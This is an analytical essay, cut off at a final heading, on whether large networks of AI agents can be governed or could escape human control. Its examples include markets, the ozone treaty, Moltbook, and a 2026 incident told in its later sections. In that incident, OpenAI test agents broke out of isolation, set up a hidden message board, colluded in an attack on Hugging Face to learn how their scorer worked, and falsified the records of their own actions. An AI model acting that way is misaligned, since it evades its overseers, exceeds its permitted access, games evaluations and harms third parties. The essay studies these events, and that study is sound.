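Many networks depend on two levels of command, a company that can close an account and a government that can give the company orders. A non-profit foundation runs the messaging service Signal, and nobody directs its users, but the service went down in October 2025 when a fault occurred in Amazon's data centres in Virginia.

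### One world or several blocs

Heylighen considered whether humanity would split into rival blocs, or "separate, competing superorganisms", and gave three reasons for thinking it unlikely. The first was that a country loses goods, technology and ideas when it cuts itself off, as North Korea has. Even a large bloc would fall behind, because progress builds on itself and small differences in speed become wide gaps, as they did between the two sides in the Cold War.

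His second reason was that global communication makes preferences and standards more alike. When two options are about equally good, people tend to choose the one they meet more often, which makes it even more common. VHS video cassettes drove out Betamax this way. Groups that hardly communicate may each settle on a different standard, but Heylighen expected a connected world to settle on one quickly. His third reason was that he thought the basic values behind different political systems were universal. Every culture condemns murder and theft and prizes health and friendship, so people could agree on standards by discussion.

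Ronfeldt replied in 2025 that it was "abundantly clear" that the spread of communication had had no such effect, "quite the contrary". He said that as China grew stronger, disputes had increased about which values are universal and who may assert them, and he thought lasting rival superorganisms had become more likely. He gives no measurements, but V-Dem's figures fit his view better than Heylighen's, because they show governments restricting freedom of expression in 44 countries rather than converging on it.

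Still, each man is right about something different. Technical standards did converge, so a laptop from Shenzhen can join a wireless network in Chicago. Everyone gains from using a protocol that others use, and few people care which one it is. Political loyalty is different, since a Chinese official gains nothing from adopting American election law merely because it is common elsewhere. Heylighen's argument about video cassettes explains why people agree on technical standards, but he stretched it to cover political loyalty.

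His argument about what a country loses by leaving also fits China poorly. He treated trade, technology and information as a package that a country must accept or refuse whole. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and became the world's largest exporter of goods, while filtering the foreign news and websites its citizens could see. It suffered little of the harm that North Korea did. Large blocs with different rules have already coexisted for longer than his argument suggests. Heylighen could answer that censorship will hold China back in the long run, as central planning held back the Soviet Union, and nobody can yet rule that out.

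### New forms beside old ones

Ronfeldt's own theory of the four forms of society does not require hierarchies to decline. He calls it TIMN, after the forms' initials (the I stands for hierarchical institutions), and links the rise of each form to a new means of communication.

| Form | Means of communication | When it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Tribes | Speech | Ages ago |
| Hierarchical institutions | Writing and printing | A couple of millennia ago |
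| Markets | Telegraph and telephone | A couple of centuries ago |
| Networks | Digital technology | Only beginning |

Each new form joins the older ones without abolishing them. As markets grew, merchants took over much of the trade that kings and guilds had controlled, but governments didn't shrink. In western Europe public spending was roughly a tenth of national income in 1870 and is more than two-fifths today. Industrial economies needed courts, schools and regulators, and produced the wealth to pay for them. A society full of powerful networks could likewise end up with more government.

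Hierarchies may still lose particular tasks. Ronfeldt expects networks to create a "commons" sector for health, education, welfare and the environment, alongside government, the market economy and civil society. Most schools and hospitals would eventually move into it, after long struggles with the governments and companies that run them now. He imagines five to ten AI-based organisations leading this sector, but says he is unsure whether he deduced them or made them up. His forecast is milder than Heylighen's because networks would join government rather than replace it, but government would still lose major responsibilities.

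TIMN explains the present better than a theory of displacement does, partly because it is compatible with more outcomes. If hierarchies stay strong, TIMN can explain this as coexistence with networks, and if networks grow, as the arrival of the fourth form. Its dates are also loose, since merchants were trading across Mesopotamia four thousand years before the telegraph. Ronfeldt first wrote about a coming transition to networks in the mid-1990s and still placed the world on its threshold in 2025, so his theory has not yet faced a hard test either.

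### The case for patience

Supporters of the displacement claim can answer that twenty years is a short time for such a change. Printing spread through Europe from the 1450s, but the Catholic Church took centuries to lose its authority over learning. Influence can also move while offices remain, so the survival of an office doesn't show that it still holds power. The Church still has a pope, and a British bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, though no monarch has refused it since 1708.

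Hierarchies may have begun to give way. Encyclopaedia Britannica stopped printing in 2012, after readers had moved to Wikipedia, which volunteers write. Linux, an operating system whose code anyone may copy and improve, has run all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers since 2017. Censorship can also count as evidence, because governments wouldn't block Wikipedia if it had no influence.

These examples support less than they seem to. Britannica was a publisher with no power to command its readers, and companies pay many of the people who write Linux. A government that blocks a website fears its influence, but that doesn't mean the site is winning. The argument for patience also conflicts with the original forecast, whose twenty years are nearly over. Heylighen allowed a longer period, half a century, only for the superorganism to become obvious to everyone. Anyone who now says that hierarchies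 will take generations to decline has replaced his timetable with one that is much harder to prove wrong.

The defence should therefore come with a test, and the history of the royal veto suggests one. Researchers could collect cases in which officials openly disagreed with a well-informed network, such as a scientific field or a community of programmers, and record who got their way, how quickly and what they lost in the process. If influence is moving to networks, officials should overrule them less often over the decades, or lose more when they do. The defence would be seriously weakened if officials in the 2050s overruled networks as easily as today, or if networks increasingly changed their plans in advance to avoid an order.

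Looking only at open disputes would miss officials who already agree with the experts, such as a health minister who signs whatever the epidemiologists recommend, so researchers would also have to record what officials wanted before they took advice. By this test, the shutdown of Fable 5 counts against the defence, because the government got its way within hours and obtained concessions before it relented. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 two weeks later also counts against it, because the government only had to ask.

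## What human control of a society-wide system means

When the United States made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5, it showed that it could stop a product, but not that it or anyone else could get a chosen result from the whole network of companies, programs and users around that product. Before asking whether such a network could escape human control, one has to know what controlling it would involve.

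Most warnings about losing control of AI don't define control, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably attain them. A lottery winner wasn't in control of winning, because she couldn't do it reliably. Nor does anyone control the sunrise by wanting it, because the sun would rise anyway. The definition concerns what people can achieve, and commanding a particular machine or person is only one means to that. Growing food is likewise only one part of getting fed, so in their example a farmer who has a good harvest but can't cook still goes hungry.

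### Four conditions

Control in this sense has four conditions, which Chin and colleagues illustrate with a delivery company. The company must be able to set and reset goals, such as sending parcels by rail when snow closes the road. It needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes. It needs requisite variety, the range of responses required under Ashby's law, such as having enough vans for the week before Christmas. The goals of its parts must also align with its own. If it pays drivers a bonus for each barcode they scan at the right address, some may scan the code and keep the parcel.

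Variety and alignment often conflict. A company that dictates every turn of its drivers' routes keeps them in line but stops them from going around a fallen tree. Partly for this reason, Chin and colleagues hold that nobody ever has absolute control. A shepherd with a good dog, for example, controls the flock without controlling each sheep.

A weakness of this definition is that a prisoner who has learned to want only what the guards allow seems to be in control, because he sets attainable goals and reaches them. Chin and colleagues partly deal with this by counting an inability to set goals in one area of life as a partial loss of control. Asking how wide a range of goals people could reach if they chose to is safer than asking whether they reach the ones they have settled for.

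### Whose control, and of what

Whether someone is in control depends on the person and the goal. Chin and colleagues write this as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), which is "yes" if the goal *g* is plausible and the system *s* can reliably achieve it. A person is in control of *g* if the function is "yes" for at least one system available to them. A person can be in control of one goal but not another, even when one is a step towards the other.

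The question "Is AI under human control?" can't be answered without specifying which people and which goal. The *Titanic* illustrates why. If the iceberg had flooded four compartments, the crew would have lost control of those compartments but probably kept the ship afloat. Because it flooded five, the ship sank. Some passengers lost their luggage and arrived late but still reached America, while most died.

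### The ozone layer

Chin and colleagues offer the ozone layer as a case in which humanity met the four conditions despite having no single government or headquarters. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987 and began to restrict the gases. Every country has since ratified it, according to the World Meteorological Organization's report *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Sensing, decision and intervention thus formed a planet-wide loop.

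The other conditions held too. Within five years governments reset the goal twice, first from halving CFC production to ending it, and then to ending it sooner. Chemical companies found substitutes, and richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. Together these gave the parties enough variety. Alignment was imperfect. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, rose after 2012 when they should have fallen. Researchers used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the rise to eastern China, the authorities there cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had dropped again.

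The ozone layer is recovering, but slowly. Ozone-destroying substances over the Antarctic peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole appeared. WMO expects the ozone layer to return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. At its worst, the 2025 hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). Ozone loss in a single season also depends on the weather, so the decline in the chemicals is better evidence of recovery.

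The loop still has to run for another forty years. Scientists review the evidence every four years, most recently in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). But the network that supplies the measurements is shrinking, and Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. With fewer stations, another breach like the one involving CFC-11 could go unnoticed.

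This was a favourable case because few companies made the gases, substitutes were within reach, and a CFC molecule doesn't change its behaviour in response to a treaty, as a trader or an AI agent might. Still, it shows that people can control some things on a planetary scale without a world government.

It also suggests a stricter standard than that of Chin and colleagues, who let observers infer a group's goals from what the group does. This is risky with humanity, because if its goals are whatever it ends up achieving, it can never fail. The ozone case is convincing because governments wrote the goal down before they reached it.

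### Five descriptions that people confuse

People who call a system "out of control" may mean that nobody controls it, that nobody could, that a few people control it and everyone else is shut out, that it resists control, or that it does harm. Here, a system resists control if its members adapt in ways that defeat attempts to steer it. Four familiar systems show that each description can be true without the others.

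| | A language | The world economy | A power grid | A secret police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody controls it | Yes | Yes, as a whole | No | No |
| Nobody could control it | Everyday speech, probably | In detail, probably | No | No |
| A few people control it | No | No, though some have great influence | Yes | Yes |
| It resists control | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes, by the public |
| It harms people | Rarely | Some of them | Mainly when it fails | Yes |

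States can control some parts of a language more easily than others. In 2003 the French government told its officials to write *courriel* instead of "email", but most people in France still say *mail*, and nobody is worse off for it. In 1928 Turkey replaced the Arabic script with a Latin alphabet within months, largely because the state ran the schools and could regulate the press. The spoken language would have been much harder to change by decree.

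Trying to control the world economy alone can cost a country tax revenue. When one country taxes profits more heavily, companies report more of their profits elsewhere. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15 per cent in 2021, so they seemed able to control this one feature together, but the United States withdrew its support in 2025. The lack of control is therefore often a matter of politics, and it would take much stronger evidence to show that no effort could control the economy.

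*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a version of that stronger claim, that people can control technology on a small scale but not on a large one, because nobody can trace effects back to causes in networks such as automated trading. This may be true of prices. Yet American stock exchanges halt all trading for fifteen minutes when the main index falls 7 per cent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. The exchanges can't choose where prices will settle, but they can reliably pause trading without knowing who started the panic.

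Unlike a language, a power grid has a few engineers who control it, and millions of people want them to. On 28 April 2025 Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity within seconds, because voltages rose faster than the grid could counter them. The grid was literally out of control that afternoon, but most homes had power again by the next morning.

A secret police can be dangerous even when humans control it. East Germany's Stasi took its orders from the ruling party and carried them out efficiently, so it was under human control. The people it spied on had no say in what it did until they began to occupy its offices in December 1989, and the state dissolved it within months. If human control were the only requirement for a global network, one that worked like the Stasi would meet it.

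### Steering, vetoing, leaving, replacing and switching off

Control also consists of separate powers, which different people may hold. Engineers steer an electricity grid by raising and lowering output from minute to minute. A regulator can veto a price rise but can't run a power station. A household with solar panels and a large battery can leave the grid. The government can replace the company that runs the grid by giving its licence to another, and the engineers can switch off whole districts to keep the rest of the grid running.

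Steering comes closest to control as Chin and colleagues define it, because it lets people bring about something new. Someone with only a veto can prevent a bad result but can't produce a good one. Leaving protects the person who leaves but changes little for those who stay, unless many others follow. Replacement can amount to control even without steering. Voters don't steer a ministry day to day, but if they can dismiss a government and reliably get different policies from the next one, they control those policies. If every party buys the same advice from the same AI system, voters may still be able to replace the government but lose most of their ability to get different policies by doing so.

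The power to switch a system off is a safeguard only to the extent that people can do without the system. The engineer Edward Ashford Lee (2021) asks in *Are We Losing Control?* whether people can still switch AI off. *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026) draws a broader point from his work, that people and machines live in obligate symbiosis, a partnership in which each side needs the other to survive. Cows live this way with the bacteria that digest their grass. Being able to kill the bacteria gives a farmer little control over the cow, because the cow can't live without them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 without disaster partly because its users had other models to turn to.

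### When a system has escaped

A system has escaped human control when people have lastingly lost the ability to set goals for it and reliably achieve them. This can happen even if the system has no aims of its own. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if fake evidence made with AI overwhelms the courts. Judges could then be unable to reach sound verdicts even though no program was trying to influence them.

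A system has escaped human control only if the loss of control is lasting, meaning that the people who suffered it have no workable way to recover with the means they have, even if somebody may find a way later. The Spanish grid did not escape when it failed in April 2025, because its engineers knew how to restart it and did. A loss can also be partial. People may lose the ability to reach some goals and keep others, or lose the power to steer a system but keep the power to leave it. For example, a government may no longer be able to decide what its citizens read online but still be able to keep its hospitals running. Any claim that a system has escaped should therefore list the goals that people can no longer reach and the powers they no longer have.

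*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets two conditions for a permanent loss of control. Humanity would have to lose meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course, and every realistic means of restoring that influence would have to be permanently gone. Dependence on machines, temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control would not be enough alone. People often delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the rules and take the decisions back.

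Sienicki and Sienicki separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to keep or regain it. They write the present level as *H*, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence. *Q* is the probability that people will avoid permanent loss of influence, given some hazardous process, so the probability of permanent loss is 1 − *Q*. For example, a parliament that gives a general emergency powers for a month has a low *H* during that month, but its *Q* is high if the powers lapse automatically and the army obeys the law. Another parliament may still vote on everything, and so have a high *H*, while its *Q* falls because the officials who could run the country without a general's computers are retiring. Neither number has an agreed scale, but the distinction shows why looking only at who decides what now can make human control seem more or less secure than it is.

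It also affects what counts as proof. If people have not regained control by 2040, for example, that does not prove they never will. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who calls a loss permanent must explain what prevents people from regaining control. Escape from control, as defined here, need not be permanent. A network that nobody could redirect for thirty years would have escaped even if people gained control of it in the thirty-first.

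### Whether there was ever any control to lose

Lee denies that control can be lost, because he thinks people never had it. He rejects what he calls "digital creationism", the belief that technology results from deliberate design. He sees programmers more as sources of mutation. Their tools and existing code shape the product more than their decisions do, and the public then determines which products survive. He cites the French philosopher Alain, who wrote that Breton boatbuilders copied the boats that came back, so that the sea itself had fashioned them. Lee suggests that Facebook may owe more to teenagers than to its engineers. He also finds it absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything.

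The argument is persuasive about where technology comes from, but it doesn't settle whether people can change the technology they have. Even if the sea fashioned the boats, a government can require every boat to carry life jackets and check that it does. The ozone treaty is a counterexample to the claim about 7.8 billion people, provided that governments may act on their behalf. Lee himself concludes that people can nudge the process, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. If the ship reliably ends up where the crew wanted it, the crew controls it by Chin and colleagues' definition. Chin and colleagues make a similar reply to the social theorists Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a social system but not command it. Shaping the conditions in which others act is a form of control when it reliably produces the intended result.

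This reply does not refute Lee's best evidence. He observes that privacy laws have mostly produced small print and pop-up windows, and that people click "accept" and give their data away. A legislature that passes such a law has nudged the system but hasn't achieved the privacy it wanted. Whether people have control, or have lost it, therefore has to be determined for each goal. English can't have escaped human control, because nobody ever controlled it. But courts would lose some control if they could no longer tell genuine evidence from fake.

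### Control over other people

Another objection is that control may not be good, even if it is possible. As Chin and colleagues report, the philosopher Sven Nyholm challenges the assumption that having control is good and losing it is bad. Self-control is usually good, but control over other people often isn't, and at its worst it is slavery. Nyholm is writing about AI, and he concludes that some forms of control over it may be wrong too. The objection is more pressing for a society-wide system such as the global brain in Heylighen's sense, because people are among its parts and whoever controlled it would control them.

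Control can be considerable without being complete, a reply that Chin and colleagues credit to a philosopher named Vacek. For example, a city can decide which side of the road people drive on without deciding where they go. Chin and colleagues add that their framework doesn't require people to control AI systems directly, as long as people can still get what they care about, such as food, friendship and reliable services. When members of a group set their own rules and can change them, their control is closer to self-control than to mastery over others, though a majority can still use such rules to oppress a minority.

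These replies limit the objection without removing it, because the definition of control does not specify who ought to have it. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge a similar gap in their measure of influence, which does not specify how influence is distributed among people. Unless the measure accounted for distribution, a world in which one dictator steered every network could score as high as a democracy.

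## The argument that such networks are too complex to govern

Who ought to control a society-wide network matters only if somebody can. Many people doubt that anyone can, and their argument usually has three premises:

1. The network can get into more situations than any overseer can tell apart and respond to.
2. Its behaviour is weakly emergent, so even people who know the rules its members follow will not see it coming.
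3. No owner or state has authority over the whole of it.

They conclude that nobody can govern it.

Suppose forty companies at a port use AI agents to book berths, lorries and customs inspections. The agents adjust to one another's bookings all night, and by morning every refrigerated lorry is waiting at the wrong terminal while fruit rots at another. The harbour master has no plan for this because nobody had thought of it. She finds no fault in any one company's software, and she can't give orders to a shipping line based abroad.

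### A premise with two uses

Heylighen used the premise about variety to argue that hierarchies are becoming obsolete. If no centre can match the variety of what it governs, ministries will have to give way to networks. But a parliament, regulator or citizens' assembly trying to redirect such a network would face the same variety. Anyone who uses the premise to welcome the decline of hierarchies therefore has to explain why it doesn't also put the networks that replace them beyond control.

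Heylighen could answer that a network regulates itself, because its members together have as much variety as the problems they face. But self-regulation doesn't guarantee human control, which requires that people can choose a goal for the whole network and reach it. Many separate adjustments may add up to a result nobody chose, as when the agents in the port all adjusted cleverly and the fruit still rotted.

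A better answer is that overseers need less variety than the premise suggests, because they can simplify what they face or watch only the few things that matter. But ministries can do that too, so this answer removes one of the main reasons to expect them to disappear. A consistent middle position is that a centre can set limits for a large network but cannot manage it in detail.

### Megasystems without clear edges

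Schneider applies the argument to AI. The classic control problem concerns a single AI system that outwits its makers, while her "megasystem control problem" involves many systems from different and often competing organisations. Each company works on the behaviour of its own product, but nobody designed these safety measures to work together, and some may conflict. Users who try to subvert the systems add to the problem. Schneider compares studying single products to explaining how a flock moves by looking at one bird.

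One of her examples is a game of hide-and-seek that OpenAI ran between two teams of simulated agents. The agents learned to hoard objects and use them against the other team, which nobody had taught them to do. This is good evidence that interaction produces unexpected behavior but no evidence that people can't govern the result, since the researchers controlled the game and could have ended it at any moment.

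Schneider adds a "network identification problem", the difficulty of telling where a network begins and ends. Networks can share apps, and some of their members may be hidden. If the harbour master wanted to suspend the system that misplaced the lorries, she would have to decide whether it includes the hauliers' route planner, or the weather service that all forty companies' agents consult. If she can't tell what belongs to the system, she doesn't know whom to call and can't check that it has stopped.

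But people often act on part of a network before they know the rest. In January 2013, Irish food inspectors announced that they had found horse meat in beef burgers. Supermarkets took the burgers off their shelves within days, since they only had to know which packets to remove, while investigators spent months tracing the meat through traders and slaughterhouses in several countries. Preventing a repeat was harder and did require someone to map the supply chain.

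### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

"Too complex" can refer to different problems. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and several dozen colleagues distinguish three ways in which groups of AI agents fail. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but can't act together, like two delivery robots that meet in a corridor and keep moving aside in the same direction. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals do avoidable damage in pursuing them. For example, a haulier's agent might book every slot at a port just to keep rivals out. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when two shops' pricing programs learn to keep prices high.

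*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu et al., 2026) cites experiments in which competing language-model agents divided a market between them without being told to. Similar collusion may already exist outside the laboratory. Economists who studied German petrol stations found that where only two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted pricing software.

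The distinction matters to an overseer because a remedy for one failure can worsen another. A common language for booking agents would reduce miscoordination at the port, but would also make it easier for the hauliers' agents to fix prices. The classification is less helpful when nobody's goals explain the outcome, as in the best-known accident among trading programs.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

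The American market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the accident in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. At 2.32 that afternoon a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, whose value followed an index of 500 large American companies. The program kept its sales at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the contracts and quickly sold them on, largely to one another. This raised the volume of trading, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period the high-speed traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Share prices fell along with the futures, and at the lowest point the Dow Jones index was about 9 per cent below its previous close.

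At 2.45 and 28 seconds, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers had time to return, and when trading resumed the price steadied and then rose. The safeguard checked only whether the next trades would move the price too far, so it could work before anyone understood the fall. The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation, and people still dispute it. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a trader who worked from his parents' house in London, and whose fake orders they believed had contributed to the fall.

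The pause did not cover individual companies' shares, which traded on other exchanges, and many kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Some sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. Within weeks regulators began to introduce pauses for individual shares on every American exchange. They could do this because one state had authority over all the exchanges, whereas no single state has authority over all the AI services around the world.

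Trading programs are also simpler than AI agents. Lee and colleagues call them a society of firms rather than a society of agents, because the programs only carry out strategies that people have fixed. The crash is strong evidence that simple programs can produce a dangerous surprise and that a crude safeguard can interrupt one, but it leaves open whether such a safeguard would work on agents that change their strategies.

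### Conventions that nobody chose

Language models do adapt to one another, and Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested what happens when many of them interact. In the standard version, a group had 24 agents, all copies of one model. Agents were paired at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points. Otherwise, both lost 50. Each agent could see only its own last five interactions, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group.

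With three of the four models, the whole group was using a single letter by about the fifteenth round. The fourth model, the oldest, took longer. Groups of 200 reached agreement about as quickly. Nobody had told the agents to agree as a group, and no agent could see that they had.

The groups also developed preferences that single agents lacked. When choosing between Q and M, agents of all four models at first picked each letter about equally often, but the groups settled on one letter much more often than the other. This happened partly because the agents responded differently to mirror-image histories. One model's agents chose M 85 per cent of the time if they had played M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M. With the letters reversed, they chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. A safety test of one new agent by itself would not have detected the group's preference.

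In a further experiment, the researchers took a group that had settled on one letter and added agents that always used the other. The share of added agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the group's initial letter. A small minority can therefore convert a whole group in some cases, but no one could have predicted the share needed without running the experiment.

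Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may have been repeating material about such games from their training data. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and found that most identified it as a coordination game and gave the strategy of sticking with a letter that had worked. Many also predicted that the players would settle on one letter. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that the models they questioned answered as if they faced a single opponent, not a group. They add that if the agents had been following a memorised script, a minority would not have been able to overturn an established letter.

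The reply is persuasive about the minorities, though knowing to stick with a winning letter may well have helped the groups converge. The dispute matters less than it seems for an overseer, who might be able to predict from published research that a group will converge, but not on which letter. The experiment supports the premise about emergence, and it also shows a way to steer a group. Anyone who can add members, including an attacker, may be able to change the group's conventions without giving orders.

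### Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that admits only AI agents as members, opened in late January 2026. Within days its agents seemed to have founded a religion, declared humanity obsolete and begun to invent a private language. Many observers took this as a first look at an AI society not directed by humans.

Li (2026) argues in *The Moltbook Illusion* that people were behind most of what they saw. The software that runs the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by their average length. Gaps of four, four, five and three hours give about 0.2, while gaps of one, one, one and 21 hours give about 1.5. Li counted agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence.

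Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 per cent were under human influence, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six widespread phenomena, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent.

Timing is indirect evidence, because an unreliable computer can also make an agent's posts irregular. Li checked the method against a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the shutdown, 88 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 37 per cent overall. This is good evidence that the irregular agents had attentive owners, but an attentive owner doesn't necessarily dictate the posts. People also influenced the regular agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that people write the files that set each agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules,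 though some owners give their agents more freedom.

The longest record of Moltbook is *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), which followed the site until 6 October. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, but a security firm found that about 17,000 people controlled them, and only about 185,000 agents ever posted or commented. The number of weekly active agents peaked near 124,000 during the launch and then fell more than tenfold. Attention followed some of the patterns seen among people, with a few posts drawing huge numbers of comments and most fading within hours. But discussions rarely went deep. Half of the larger ones had no more than about three levels of replies, and longer discussions were wider rather than deeper. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) similarly found that agents mostly broadcast their comments, while Reddit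 users more often answered one another.

Agents left to talk among themselves also became more repetitive. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) tracked 30,076 regularly active agents and found that each agent's posts grew less varied over the weeks, and slightly more like those of other agents. The agents that stayed original tended to have owners who kept giving them new material and stepped in when they repeated themselves. The finding about owners is only suggestive, because it rests on interviews with 11 people and a survey of 53. The paper also cites an early study in which Moltbook's agents did not settle into shared norms. This is consistent with the letter experiment if conventions form only when agents are rewarded for matching, since Moltbook's agents had no such reward.

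Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that networks of agents escape control. Its operators could also change it. Four accounts had produced about a third of all comments, and after the operators intervened, such mass posting fell from 32.1 to 0.5 per cent of activity. But little was at stake on the site, and its agents had no difficult task that they could do better together. Moltbook also supports Schneider's worry about identification, because for a time anyone could post as any agent, and an authority trying to hold somebody responsible for a post might not have found the right person.

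### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents with a difficult task did start to work together. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and it meant the agents to work in isolation, without internet access. But they found a way to leave messages for one another and to get online, and they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the main week of the incident. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group, studied the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to join the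 attack.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer for their exercises worked. Many had received exercises that were impossible to solve. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the exercises that came up on the board. The agents soon found a way to produce the answers without solving anything, but they believed that the scorer would notice. It didn't make the check they feared, so the attack gained them nothing.

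The board worked by stigmergy, since one agent left a request for help and others found it and added to it. The group started without a leader, but one emerged. While this agent was active, it handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled had received work that traced back to it. In Hammond and colleagues' terms this was collusion, because the agents cooperated well, against the wishes of the people responsible for them.

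OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. One of its teams saw agents using an earlier board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in July didn't know how significant this was. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes what followed the attack, and *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the dates on which Hugging Face's systems were affected.

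| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5–8 | OpenAI's security team deals with the outage, and its repairs happen to erase the agents' board |
| 8 | Agents set up a new board |
| 11 | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent system has broken in |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affects its own data |
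| 19 | An alert goes off at OpenAI, which begins to stop the agents |
| 20 | OpenAI finds that its own agents were the attackers |
| 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |

The evidence has limits. METR's investigators had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also don't know why many of the attacking agents stopped running on 12 July, so Hugging Face's defence may be only part of the reason the attack ended.

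### Watching a few things

The premise about variety is true, but an overseer does not need a separate response to every state of the network. A thousand agents, each either busy or idle, can together be in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different states, and nobody could prepare a response to each. But if the harbour master only wants to keep bookings below 5,000 an hour, she has to tell just two cases apart, and she can respond by either leaving the system alone or pausing it. Ashby's law still holds, because it concerns only the differences that matter to the result she wants. The safeguard in Chicago worked this way.

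This kind of control is narrow. The harbour master can prevent a jam by pausing the bookings, but she can't get the fruit to market. Holding a figure near a target over the long run is harder than imposing a limit, though sometimes possible. The United States Federal Reserve aims for inflation of 2 per cent without trying to predict what anyone will buy. Consumer prices rose 9.1 per cent in the year to June 2022 and 3 per cent in the following year, and economists disagree about how much the Federal Reserve contributed to the fall in inflation.

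The attack on Hugging Face weakens the case for watching only a few things, because somebody has to choose them in advance. OpenAI's security staff treated the outage in early July as a security incident and removed exposed credentials. The alert that finally led to the agents also concerned unusual use of credentials. The danger came from agents talking to one another, which OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag to the people running the test.

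The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, because they believed that the scorer would read them. METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it checked. A few simple measurements can be enough to govern a very complex network, but only if its members can't tamper with the measurements.

### Stopping what nobody predicted

A network can behave in ways nobody predicted and still be easy to stop. Doctors can't predict which patient will react badly to a new drug, but they can stop giving it. The argument from emergence therefore also has to assume that people can only stop what they have foreseen, and the pause in Chicago is a clear counterexample to that assumption.

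The 2026 attack is another such case, and it doesn't refute this reply. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had never handled anything quite like the intrusion, and that it had detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' teams made contact. The identification problem didn't prevent this defence, because Hugging Face didn't need to know who owned the agents to shut them out.

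Stopping a network only helps if it stays stopped, however. When OpenAI's repairs erased the first message board, the agents built another within days because they still had reasons to send messages. Some harm is also irreversible by the time anyone notices it. The American exchanges could cancel 20,000 absurd trades, but nobody can undo the theft of medical records or the failure of a hospital's equipment during an operation. The danger of an unpredictable network therefore depends on how much irreversible damage it can do before somebody stops it, and agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days.

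### Parts that have owners

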